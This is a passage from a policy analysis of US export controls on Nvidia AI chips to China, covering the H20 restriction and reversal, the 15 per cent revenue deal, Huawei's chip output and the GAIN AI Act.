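Sacks used this argument to defend the government's decision in July 2025 to let H20 sales resume. He said that America was not selling China its "latest and greatest" chips but could still take business from Huawei and limit its push for a larger share of the world market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). His colleague Sriram Krishnan said in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) that America wins if most of the world uses American chips, models and applications, and that "the metric is market share." He suggested measuring it by counting the tokens, or fragments of text, processed by models running on each country's technology, though nobody can reliably count them in China.

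This version of the argument depends on selling a chip good enough to take business from Huawei in China but too weak to help Chinese AI much, even in bulk. Sacks put America one to two years ahead in chips and about six months ahead in models, according to the Lexington Institute's *Global Dominance for U.S. AI Tech Stack is a National Security Goal*. On those figures, a two-year-old chip would roughly match China's best. The H200, which Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to China, was well above that level.

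The argument appealed to an administration that had promised both to beat China and to sell more American goods. In July 2025 the administration released an AI Action Plan that called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries, and it also cleared the H20 for sale to China. Huang's reasoning let officials present the two decisions as one policy, in which the United States would keep the best chips at home and sell older ones to hold the Chinese market. It also gave them a patriotic reason to do what the country's most valuable chip company wanted. Huang had said in May 2025 that the sales would also bring jobs and tax revenue and reduce the trade deficit.

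*Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (BusinessWorld, 2025) took a harsher view, calling China a "useful bogeyman" that officials forgot whenever an American company wanted to sell there. Sacks had just defended the administration's attempt to override state AI laws by saying those laws would let China "race ahead", and in the same week the administration approved chip sales to China. That is a fair complaint about the rhetoric, but the two positions are consistent if the aim is market share, since fewer rules at home and more customers abroad both help American companies grow.

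The argument is harder to reconcile with the government's demand for a cut of the chipmakers' sales in China. As Axios noted, if those sales matter because they pay for American research, the government was taking away some of the benefit.

### The three principles of December 2026

By the time Huang testified in December 2026, lawmakers were investigating whether Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally, and his written statement to the Senate was careful. He listed three principles: that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, that America should always get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country, and that open models are important to America's freedom to innovate, partly because researchers can examine them and make them safer.

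A year earlier, at CSIS, Huang had listed a different set of three principles. The first was to keep advanced technology from adversaries where America did not want them to have it, the second was to give American companies "the best and first", and the third was to spread American standards abroad and use the income for research. In the 2026 statement, he moved spreading American technology to the top and added open models. Protecting national security was no longer one of the numbered principles, although he wrote elsewhere in the statement that it "comes first". He did not mention Huawei, the $50 billion market or any sale to China.

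The principle about American access is close to the purpose of the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had fought the year before, but the act would have made that principle a legal duty. Open models fit Nvidia's interests better. Anyone who downloads one needs hardware to run it, and if China leads in open models, as Huang believes, it matters a great deal to Nvidia whose chips they run on best.

Two days before the Senate hearing, Huang again warned, in prepared remarks for a closed House interview, that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). During the interview, he went further than the administration ever had. According to the summary in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar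 Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), he testified that selling even Blackwell chips to China would be good for America.

### How firmly software holds a customer

Huang's description of CUDA's hold over small companies is well founded. A start-up that does not yet know which cloud provider it will use has good reason to write software for the chip that all of them offer. Large companies have more choice. In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued to Huang that the customers who bring in most of Nvidia's revenue can afford to write their own software. Patel cited Anthropic, which had just agreed to use several gigawatts' worth of Google's chips, and OpenAI's deals with AMD. Huang answered that Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend", and that the big cloud companies buy most of their Nvidia chips for outside customers.

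Even if he is right about the American market, the most important Chinese buyers are more like Anthropic than like a start-up. They are large enough to pay engineers to move their models to another chip, and their government wants them to. Alibaba designs its own AI chips through a subsidiary, T-Head.

There is also evidence that the hold is strong, but it helps Nvidia's case less than it might seem to. In July, Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese-made chips had taken more than half of the home market while Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. After nearly four years of controls, Chinese developers still wanted Nvidia's chips for the hardest work. If their attachment lasts that long without free access to the chips, America can restrict sales for some time before it loses them. However, developers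 are partly attached to Nvidia's faster hardware, and market figures cannot separate that from the pull of CUDA.

### Where Nvidia's Chinese customers went

Many Chinese buyers have moved to domestic suppliers, as Huang predicted. The research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, down 44 per cent from a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. T-Head had 7 per cent of the market, and the smaller Chinese makers Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together had 12 per cent.

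A fall of 44 per cent implies that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million chips in the same months of 2025, so it lost some 530,000. Huawei gained about half that number. That autumn Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said its Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews (*Глава Huawei*, 2026). But IDC's count still had Nvidia ahead, and Huawei conceded that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect.

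It is less clear that American policy drove the buyers away, because Beijing was also pushing them to leave. In September 2025 it told China's technology giants to stop buying Nvidia's chips. According to Benzinga's *White House AI Czar David Sacks Warns Washington Must Let US Chipmakers* (2025), Sacks took this as a reason to loosen the controls and warned that America could otherwise forfeit the race to Huawei. Three months later, within days of Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China, Sacks had begun to doubt the plan. "They're rejecting our chips," he said in Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025), and he thought this was because China wanted to be independent in semiconductors.

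The doubt proved mostly justified. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, testified in June 2026 that no H200s had reached China by that April. Some arrived later under licence, but they brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia reported that Chinese restrictions had stopped it from selling the full number of H200s that Washington had licensed, and it took a charge of $0.4 billion.

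Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, suggested other reasons for the poor sales. Some Chinese officials might have been holding out for Blackwells, and companies might already have been getting better chips through smuggling, rental or purchases abroad. His main reply to Huang was that China seeks self-sufficiency whatever America sells. Chinese companies came to lead in high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and drones even though America had no comparable export controls on any of these.

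The examples show that open trade does not protect against Chinese competitors. They also partly support Huang's argument, because in several of those industries Chinese companies went on to take much of the world market, which is what he fears will happen in AI chips. A government that already wants independence can also want it more urgently after a foreign supplier cuts it off. The sales figures cannot show how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused, because nobody knows what Beijing would have allowed its companies to buy if there had been no controls.

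### How much Huawei can make

Huawei can profit from Nvidia's absence only if it can supply the customers, and the hawks' best evidence is that its chips are weaker and its output much smaller. Feith testified that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. The newest of these Huawei chips, the Ascend 950PR, had been on sale for three months and still lagged the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. He also cited IFP's estimates that in 2026 American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300s, the chip in the GB300 systems, and Huawei the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000, or about 1 to 2 per cent as much.

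IFP favours the controls, but a rough check using IDC's sales count also shows that the gap is enormous. At its pace from the first half of the year, Huawei would ship about 1.14 million chips in China in 2026. At Feith's ratio of five to eight Huawei chips for each of Nvidia's best, that is equivalent to 143,000 to 229,000 of Nvidia's best chips, or 2 to 3 per cent of the American total. Even that is probably too generous, because it treats every Huawei chip as the company's best model.

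White House officials had a very different view of Huawei's capabilities when they approved the H200. According to Bloomberg reporting that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, quoted to the Commerce Secretary, they expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. They were also impressed by Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, which performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of its most advanced Blackwell chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) letter replied that CloudMatrix needs 384 chips to do this, more than five times as many as the NVL72's 72. China has plenty of electricity to run such a system but is short of chips, so using five in place of one is an inefficient way to catch up.

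Moolenaar added that the 910C was hardly a Chinese achievement. The analysis firm TechInsights had found that the chip's main parts came from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC had made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company before the Commerce Department intervened. Moolenaar doubted that China could produce the 910C on its own at scale, "or even at all".

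Both forecasts were wrong. Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, which Moolenaar's letter gave little reason to expect, although old stocks of Taiwanese parts may account for some of the rise. At about 1.1 million a year, shipments were still well short of the few million in the other forecast.

Controls further up the supply chain limit China's chip production. Since 2019 the United States has worked with the Netherlands to keep China from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Other controls cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Moolenaar cited a Wall Street Journal report that China's chip shortage had become so severe by November 2025 that the government was rationing production at SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, to put Huawei's orders first.

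This shortage weakens Sacks and Krishnan's argument that selling chips to China would take revenue from Huawei. While Huawei has more orders than it can fill, a Chinese company that buys an H200 frees a Huawei chip for another customer, so Huawei loses little and China gets both chips. Competition from Nvidia might still hurt Huawei somewhat by forcing it to lower prices and by making its orders less steady, which would make new factories harder to plan. The effect would be much larger if Huawei's output caught up with demand.

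### What the controls did to Chinese AI

Chinese AI companies say chips are their main constraint, and Feith cited public statements to that effect from leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek. They may be complaining in the hope that Washington will ease its controls, but complaining is also awkward in a country whose government is promoting domestic chips, so their statements deserve some weight. Moolenaar wrote in his letter that America has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, a figure from the research group Epoch AI.

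Chinese models trail by much less than one would expect from these numbers. Huang and Sacks both guessed in late 2025 that the gap was about six months, and the strong results of Kimi K3 the following summer make it hard to argue for a much longer one. At CSIS, Huang said that the controls were supposed to set China's AI industry back and that this "absolutely has not happened".

But Chinese developers were still using a great deal of American technology, which weakens this conclusion. Huang himself told senators in December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Feith's testimony included an independent estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The midpoint would be about a third of China's total computing power.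 Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. And for about a year, until BIS issued a clarification on 31 May 2026, a gap in the rules apparently let their subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore buy Blackwell servers.

Chinese labs have also copied American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to large numbers of questions. This can narrow the gap with far less computing power than the original developer needed.

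The small gap between the models therefore shows that leaky controls did not keep China far behind, but leaves open whether tight ones would. It is also poor evidence of Huawei's strength, since so much of the work ran on Nvidia's chips.

More legal sales would immediately add to China's computing power. An H200 has about a quarter of the processing performance of a GB300 by BIS's measure, so a million H200s would equal about 264,000 GB300s. That is more than IFP's highest estimate of Huawei's total output in 2026. Beijing has so far allowed in far fewer H200s, but Moolenaar was writing about "potentially millions", and a sales policy that succeeded on Sacks's terms would mean sales on that scale.

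### Exports and money for research

So far there is little sign of Huawei dominating world markets. In September 2026 the company was exploring sales in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt, and its next chip, the Ascend 960, was due in 2027 and still expected to trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei cannot meet demand in China, so it has few chips to spare for other countries. Beijing might send some abroad for diplomatic reasons, but that would leave fewer for Chinese AI developers.

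Nvidia's research does not seem to have suffered either. In his interview with Patel, Huang promised a new product every year: Vera Rubin in 2026, a stronger version in 2027 and another generation, Feynman, after that. He also said Nvidia had a shortage of GPUs. When a company can sell everything it makes, chips that do not go to China go to other buyers, and the company loses little revenue. The exception is stock that no one else wants, such as the H20 chips over which Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. The argument about research money would be stronger if demand elsewhere fell, because sales to China would then be extra income.

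At the Axios event where Krishnan spoke, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that selling chips to China defeats the administration's own purpose, because Chinese companies use them to improve models that compete with American ones. Feith also thinks it is a mistake to judge success by Nvidia's share of the Chinese market. American chips help Chinese companies build better models and cloud services, which they can sell to third countries. America would then gain in the chip layer of Huang's cake but lose in the layers above it.

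A defender of the sales can answer that a Chinese model is at least partly an American product if it runs on Nvidia's chips rather than Huawei's. How much that matters depends on where the profits and power in AI turn out to lie. Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the December 2026 hearing, said in his opening statement that the race "is not simply about market share" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

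### How fast China could catch up

Much of Huang's case rests on how fast China's chip industry is growing. He said at CSIS that it was doubling every year while the West's grew by 20 to 30 per cent, and that at those rates "it doesn't take long to catch up". IFP estimates American output of AI computing power in 2026 at between 43 and 111 times Huawei's. If Huawei doubled its output every year and American companies increased theirs by 25 per cent, that ratio would shrink by a factor of 1.6 annually, and Huawei would catch up in eight to ten years.

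Even that is optimistic for Huawei. Huang's figure of 20 to 30 per cent is for the whole Western chip industry, and the AI part is growing much faster than the rest. Huawei would also have to keep doubling for a decade without the best chipmaking machines. Feith cited a forecast by McGuire that Nvidia's lead per chip could widen to 17-fold by 2027.

Other forecasts favour the Chinese companies, at least within China. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that they were expected to greatly expand their share of the home market, and analysts in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Nvidia and AMD to lose nearly all of it. Both sides can accept these predictions, because domestic suppliers could hold 90 per cent of a market that is still severely short of computing power.

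The forecasts all depend on chipmaking equipment, which China still buys in enormous quantities from Japanese and Dutch companies, and from American ones that ship from factories abroad. Feith, who would restrict both chips and equipment, admits that this is a weakness in the hawks' position. If the purchases continue, Huawei's output may grow quickly whatever Washington does about finished chips, and America could lose both the Chinese market and its lead. Ben Thompson, who interviewed Huang for Stratechery, called it "precisely backwards" to restrict chips while letting China buy the machines that make them. He would restrict the machines and let Nvidia sell its chips in China.

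How much those eight to ten years matter depends on the older dispute about whether AGI is near. Selling chips gives China more computing power immediately, while America may lose customers and influence in the 2030s if it refuses to sell. Congress cannot use 2026 sales figures to decide which should count for more.

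## The H20: restricted in April 2025, cleared for sale in July

The H20 was the first chip to test these arguments and the weakest of those in dispute. Nvidia had designed it to fall just under the 2023 limits and was selling it to China without a licence. The Trump administration blocked the sales in April 2025, promised in July to allow them again, and asked in August for a share of the revenue.

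### The licence requirement

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, or to any company with a Chinese parent. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two, according to a company filing quoted by TipRanks. The 2023 rule was not based on either property. On 14 April officials said the requirement would last for the "indefinite future".

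The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. American rules already barred companies from knowingly supplying even fairly weak chips for one. Under those rules, a system counts as a supercomputer if it can perform at least 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second and fits within 41,600 cubic feet. In *The H20 Problem*, IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach that speed in less than half the space. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered some $16 billion worth, or about 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each. To stay within the rule, they would have had to spread the chips over nearly 500 installations, although AI developers normally want their chips together.

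The House select committee on China later put the threshold at about 4,550 chips, apparently because it used the slower of the H20's two 32-bit speeds. At that threshold, the order would still have filled nearly 300 supercomputers. IFP had less evidence that anyone had already broken the rule. It relied mainly on a Tencent code repository that mentioned H20s in connection with training a large model, but the instructions there covered only fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its main training.

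IFP published its analysis on 15 April, the day Nvidia disclosed the restriction and six days after the government imposed it. The paper therefore cannot have prompted the decision, but it became the standard defence of it.

Nvidia at first expected a charge of $5.5 billion, the figure Huang later used in interviews. In May, Nvidia (2025) reported that the actual charge was $4.5 billion, for unsold chips and for supplies it had committed to buy. The company still sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April. Without the restriction it would have sold about $7.1 billion worth, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

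### Slow arithmetic, fast memory

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is less than a sixth of the H200's, which partly supports Trump's later description of the chip as "obsolete". But its memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second is close to the H200's 4.8, and bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model.

A language model generates its answer one token at a time. In the simplest case, the chip must read the whole model from memory for every token. If a model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and each takes up one byte, an H20 needs about 17.5 milliseconds to read them but only about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic. It can therefore generate about 57 tokens a second for a single user. The H200 has more computing power but would generate only about 69.

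The H200's advantage grows when many people use the model at once, because a chip can read the parameters once and use them for everybody's next token. On these idealised figures, the H20 would run out of computing power at about 37 users and the H200 at about 200. The H20 is therefore good for some kinds of inference but poor for training large models, so both sides could quote accurate figures about it.

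ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* pointed out that the shift towards inference also made China's scattered data centres more useful. Training a large model works best with many chips in one place, but separate data centres can each run the trained model for their own users.

No Chinese chip was as good as the H20. Huawei's best, the Ascend 910C, reportedly ran inference at about 60 per cent of the H100's speed, while IFP estimated that the H20 was 20 per cent faster than the H100. On those figures, the H20 was about twice as fast as the 910C.

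### Huang's lobbying and the July reversal

Huang had lobbied the president before the restriction took effect. Belanger (2025), in *Trump caving on Nvidia H20 export curbs*, cites an NPR report that the administration dropped a plan for new H20 curbs after Huang paid $1 million for a seat at a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. NPR published the story on 9 April, the day the government told Nvidia it needed a licence.

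Transformer attributes the later reversal to this lobbying too. The dinner may have helped Huang's access to Trump, but it did not prevent the restriction, which came afterwards. Huang met Trump again in Washington in July and then travelled to Beijing. On 14 July Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had promised to grant the licences.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the sales with the familiar argument that America gains if China uses its technology, and he played down the risk by calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best chip", according to Computing's *Nvidia, AMD strike deal to pay 15% of China chip sales*. He also said the H20 was part of trade negotiations to restore exports of rare earths, which China had restricted, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025) reported. Manufacturers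 need these metals for magnets and many electronic goods.

These reasons are hard to reconcile. The H20 was not much to offer for rare earths if it was obsolete and China already had an equivalent, as Trump said in August. But if China would give something up for it, the critics were right that it was valuable. The administration could answer that a chip may matter to Chinese companies without threatening American security, but it would have to support that answer with an assessment of the chip's military and AI uses. Lutnick's ranking of Nvidia's products was not such an assessment.

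The United States had also put the H20 controls into trade talks. Governments often bargain with tariffs, but Washington had rarely bargained with national-security controls. Doing so gave China a reason to ask for more concessions.

### The protest

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, had strongly supported the April restriction. On 18 July he wrote to Lutnick, objecting to officials ranking the H20 against other American chips. He said they should instead compare it with chips that China could make for itself "at a relevant scale" (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025). He cited an estimate by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025.

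That estimate looks too low, because IDC later counted more than 300,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in the first half of that year, though some may have come from old stock. But Moolenaar's point still holds, because even at 600,000 a year, Huawei would have shipped fewer than half as many chips as the three Chinese companies had ordered from Nvidia, and the H20 was the better chip for inference.

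Moolenaar proposed a limit that would rise with China's own technology and stay slightly above it, rather than a ban on every chip. This was close to the White House's idea of selling China chips about as good as China's best, except that Moolenaar also cared about quantity. A million chips that only match Huawei's would greatly help China, which cannot make a million itself. He also appealed to the administration's hope of making American technology the world standard, warning that China could use H20s to build free models and have the world adopt those instead.

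Democrats complained more loudly than Republican hawks, who had supported Trump's restriction more readily than they opposed his reversal. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, and Gregory Meeks, his counterpart on Foreign Affairs, accused the administration of using the controls as a "bargaining chip", according to The Hill's *Democrats blast Lutnick for reversal on China, semiconductors*. On 28 July five senior Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, expressed "grave concern" in a letter, which Sen. Mark Warner's office released in *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration’s Decision* (2025). According to another report in The Hill, the critics also included "at least one key Republican".

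The alliance of hawks and safety advocates sent Lutnick its own letter on the same day as the senators. ARI announced and published the letter and apparently organised it, though the text names no organiser. Half of the twenty signatories listed past government or military posts. They included Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency; Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral; and Diana Banks Thompson, a Pentagon official under Obama.

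ARI's announcement, *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s* (MacKenzie), introduced Carson as a former under secretary of the army and quoted him on China's military. The signatories ended their letter by insisting that the decision was about national security, not trade. Lutnick had already said publicly that it was partly about trade, so they were asking him to abandon a bargain as well as change his mind about the chip.

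### A 15 per cent share

Nvidia had still not shipped any H20s under the new policy when Trump demanded a share of the revenue. On 11 August he told reporters that Huang had asked him to release the chip and that he had replied, "I want you to pay us as a country something". Trump asked for 20 per cent, and Huang negotiated him down to 15. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). Some of the BIS staff and lawyers responsible for the licences learned of the deal from the news.

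Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, told Fortune (2025) that the payment was an add-on to the trade truce and a chance to raise some revenue. The timing fits his account, since the government had promised the licences nearly a month earlier without mentioning a fee.

The most direct legal objection is that the Export Control Reform Act says "no fee may be charged in connection with" a licence application. AIwire (2025) suggested that the act might allow the payment as a regulatory fee supporting oversight, but this is hard to reconcile with that wording. It also conflicts with Trump's account, in which the money was for the country and unrelated to BIS's cost of checking an application.

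If Nvidia could not get the licences without agreeing to pay, the payment was connected with them even if the documents did not mention it. A defender of the deal might say that the payment lay outside the licensing process, and one BIS official said that the licences did not mention it. But Thea Kendler, who ran export licensing under Biden, thought the legal authority for such a side deal was "murky".

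The Constitution's Export Clause may be another obstacle. It reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." According to Tom's Hardware, the Supreme Court applied the clause in 1998 and sided with an exporter against a harbour charge of 0.125 per cent of a cargo's value, which the government had called a user fee. Nvidia's rate was 120 times as high. But TSMC makes the H20 in Taiwan, and the chips can go to China without entering the United States. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, acknowledges that the clause may protect only goods that leave American soil, a question the Supreme Court has not settled.

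Vivian Dong, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, makes a broader argument that does not depend on where the chips are shipped from. She argues that only Congress can levy taxes, and that a charge that raises general revenue is a tax whatever the president calls it. She thinks cloud companies, rival chipmakers and American chip buyers could sue if they could show that the licences had harmed them.

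Nvidia had little reason to sue, since it had agreed to the terms and wanted the licences. As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) had found no court decision interpreting the ban on fees. The objections to the 15 per cent are strong, particularly the one based on the export law, but no judge had ruled on them by then. When Trump later wanted 25 per cent of H200 sales, his administration collected it as an import tariff, for which it could cite a statute.

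Many hawks had objections to the deal that did not depend on whether it was legal. The payment did not make the H20 less useful to Chinese buyers. Moolenaar did not want the government to have a financial incentive to approve sales that help Chinese AI. Krishnamoorthi argued that the government should ban the chips if they were dangerous, and that charging for them signaled to China and America's allies that security was "negotiable for the right fee".

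### Beijing's response

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20, meaning hidden features that might let outsiders track the chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August officials pressed Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

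The regulator could point to American proposals to put location tracking into exported chips, though it did not publish evidence of a flaw. IFP's *The H20 Problem* had recommended such tracking to catch smugglers, favouring a method that would reveal roughly which country a chip was in. To a Chinese official, this was still a proposal to use a foreign supplier's chips to monitor their owners. Supporters of the controls had therefore given Beijing a defensible reason to steer its companies towards Huawei.

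The regulator may have believed the allegation, used it to promote domestic chips, or hoped to get a better chip out of Washington. Trump had given it some reason for that last hope on 11 August, when he said he might let Nvidia sell China a reduced version of Blackwell. Any of the three motives would have led Beijing to discourage H20 purchases, so its behaviour does not show which mattered most.

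### What Nvidia sold

According to AIwire, Nvidia ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC on top of a stock of 600,000 to 700,000. The government granted licences in August for certain products and customers. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, reports about $60 million in revenue under those licences.

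At IFP's price of $12,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 H20s, or less than 0.5 per cent of the 1.3 million on order that spring. The government's 15 per cent share would be $9 million. In August The Philadelphia Inquirer calculated that the same share of the $7.1 billion Nvidia expected from a single quarter would have been $1.1 billion.

Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in November 2025 that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). Chinese companies had been eager to buy in the spring, and Chinese chips did not improve enough by the autumn to explain the collapse in demand. Pressure from Beijing is the likelier cause, though the limited American licences and months of uncertainty probably also hurt sales.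 AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that a year later Kress, by then interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H20's generation, Hopper, to China.

The twenty signatories got much of what they wanted, since hardly any H20s went to China legally after the reversal. This was because of the Chinese government, which could reverse its position as easily as Trump had.

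### Why the restriction lasted three months

BIS had imposed the April requirement in letters to Nvidia and AMD rather than through a new rule, and the administration could reverse the policy without withdrawing them. The H20 still needed a licence, but before Nvidia had filed its new applications, officials promised to grant one. Several departments normally review a licence application on its merits, and Jeannette Chu, a former BIS adviser, asked how that review could work in this case. Nvidia's announcement came exactly three months after the "indefinite" restriction of 14 April.

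Moolenaar could do little quickly about the July clearance, even though he was a committee chairman from the president's own party. He asked Lutnick for a briefing by 8 August on eight topics, including how many chips would go to China and what had changed since April. Neither he nor the other critics could stop a licence by writing letters. The president could also offer the H20 in trade talks because he could lift the restriction without anyone else's approval. If the restriction had been in a statute with no waiver, Lutnick would have had to tell the Chinese that only Congress could lift it.

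The executive branch's freedom to act without Congress had also made the April restriction possible. A bill to block the H20 would have taken months at best, and Nvidia could have shipped much of the $16 billion order in that time. That speed helped the hawks and their safety allies until the administration used the same freedom to clear the chip in July. That autumn, the hawks and their allies backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have written chip limits into law and covered the H20 by counting memory bandwidth.

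## The GAIN AI Act: passed by the Senate, dropped from the final bill

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed it on 2 September 2025, three weeks after Trump announced the 15 per cent share of H20 sales. The Senate passed it on 9 October as part of the annual defence bill. Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it, and in early December House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final bill.

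### What a seller had to certify

Companies already needed a licence from BIS to ship advanced chips to China, and the act would have made them attach a certificate to the application. The draft in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would have given American buyers a right of first refusal. The seller would first have had to publish a notice of the planned sale, wait at least 15 business days for American buyers to come forward, and give them preference if they did.

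The seller also had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for the same or a comparable chip, and that it did not expect the export to cause a backlog or use up production capacity that American buyers needed. It could not offer the foreign customer a better price. BIS had to refuse any application without the certificate.

BIS could still refuse a licence on security grounds to a seller with a certificate. The act also gave the president no power to waive the certificate, so Trump could not have offered in trade talks with Beijing to ignore an American customer's unfilled order.

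### Two versions of the act

Critics and supporters sometimes argued about different texts. The September draft required a licence to send advanced chips to any country outside three groups that include most American allies. It required the certificate for far fewer countries: those under a comprehensive American arms embargo, such as China, and any "country of concern". The draft defined the latter as a country that the Director of National Intelligence judged to be hosting, or planning to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. If a friendly country let China build a naval base there, its companies could therefore have had to wait behind American buyers for chips.

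The Senate seems to have changed little before it passed the bill. *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process* (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a summary from the law firm Akin, lists the same exempt country groups, 15-day period and definition of a country of concern.

The sponsors later made larger changes in separate bills. John Moolenaar produced a House version on 30 October. On 6 November, Banks and Warren introduced the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) with four other senators, including Tom Cotton and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. Negotiators on the defence bill could have used this revised text instead of the text the Senate had passed.

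| | September draft | November Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | For every country outside three groups that include most US allies | For about two dozen countries, including China, and for companies headquartered in them |
| Certificate | For arms-embargoed countries and "countries of concern" | For every sale that needs a licence under the act |
| TPP of 4,800 | Non-binding statement that BIS should refuse licences for such chips | One of several tests for a covered chip |
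| Memory bandwidth | Covers chips with at least 1,400 gigabytes per second | Same |
| Chips left out | No exclusion by use | Chips not designed or marketed for data centres |
| Public notice | Gives price and quantity | Need not give customer, price, contract terms or delivery dates |
| American companies abroad | No special exemption | "Trusted" companies need no licence outside countries of concern |

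The bandwidth test brought in the H20, whose memory moves 4,000 gigabytes a second, nearly three times the act's limit.

In the September draft, the TPP figure of 4,800 appeared only in a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) wrongly described it as a ban on exporting anything stronger to any country, which would have stopped Nvidia from selling the H100 outside the United States. The November bill dropped that statement and used 4,800 as one more test for whether a chip was covered. This made little practical difference, because the density test would already cover a chip with that much computing power unless it used more than 3,000 square millimetres of silicon, several times as much as the H100 uses.

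Dropping the statement mattered more because the statement was the only part of the draft that opposed selling China the strongest chips even if no American buyer wanted them.

### An order for 10,000 H20s

Suppose the November bill is law and a Chinese cloud company orders 10,000 H20s for a data centre in Malaysia. At IFP's estimate of $12,000 a chip, the order is worth $120 million. The act applies even though the chips are going to Malaysia, because the buyer has its headquarters in China.

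Nvidia publishes a notice that the chips are available, without naming the customer or the price. An American start-up asks for 2,000 of them within 15 business days. The start-up then has another 15 business days to take "material steps" towards the purchase, such as signing a contract. If it does, it gets its 2,000 chips and Nvidia has 8,000 left for the Chinese company. If it doesn't, BIS's regulations determine when Nvidia can go ahead with the Chinese sale.

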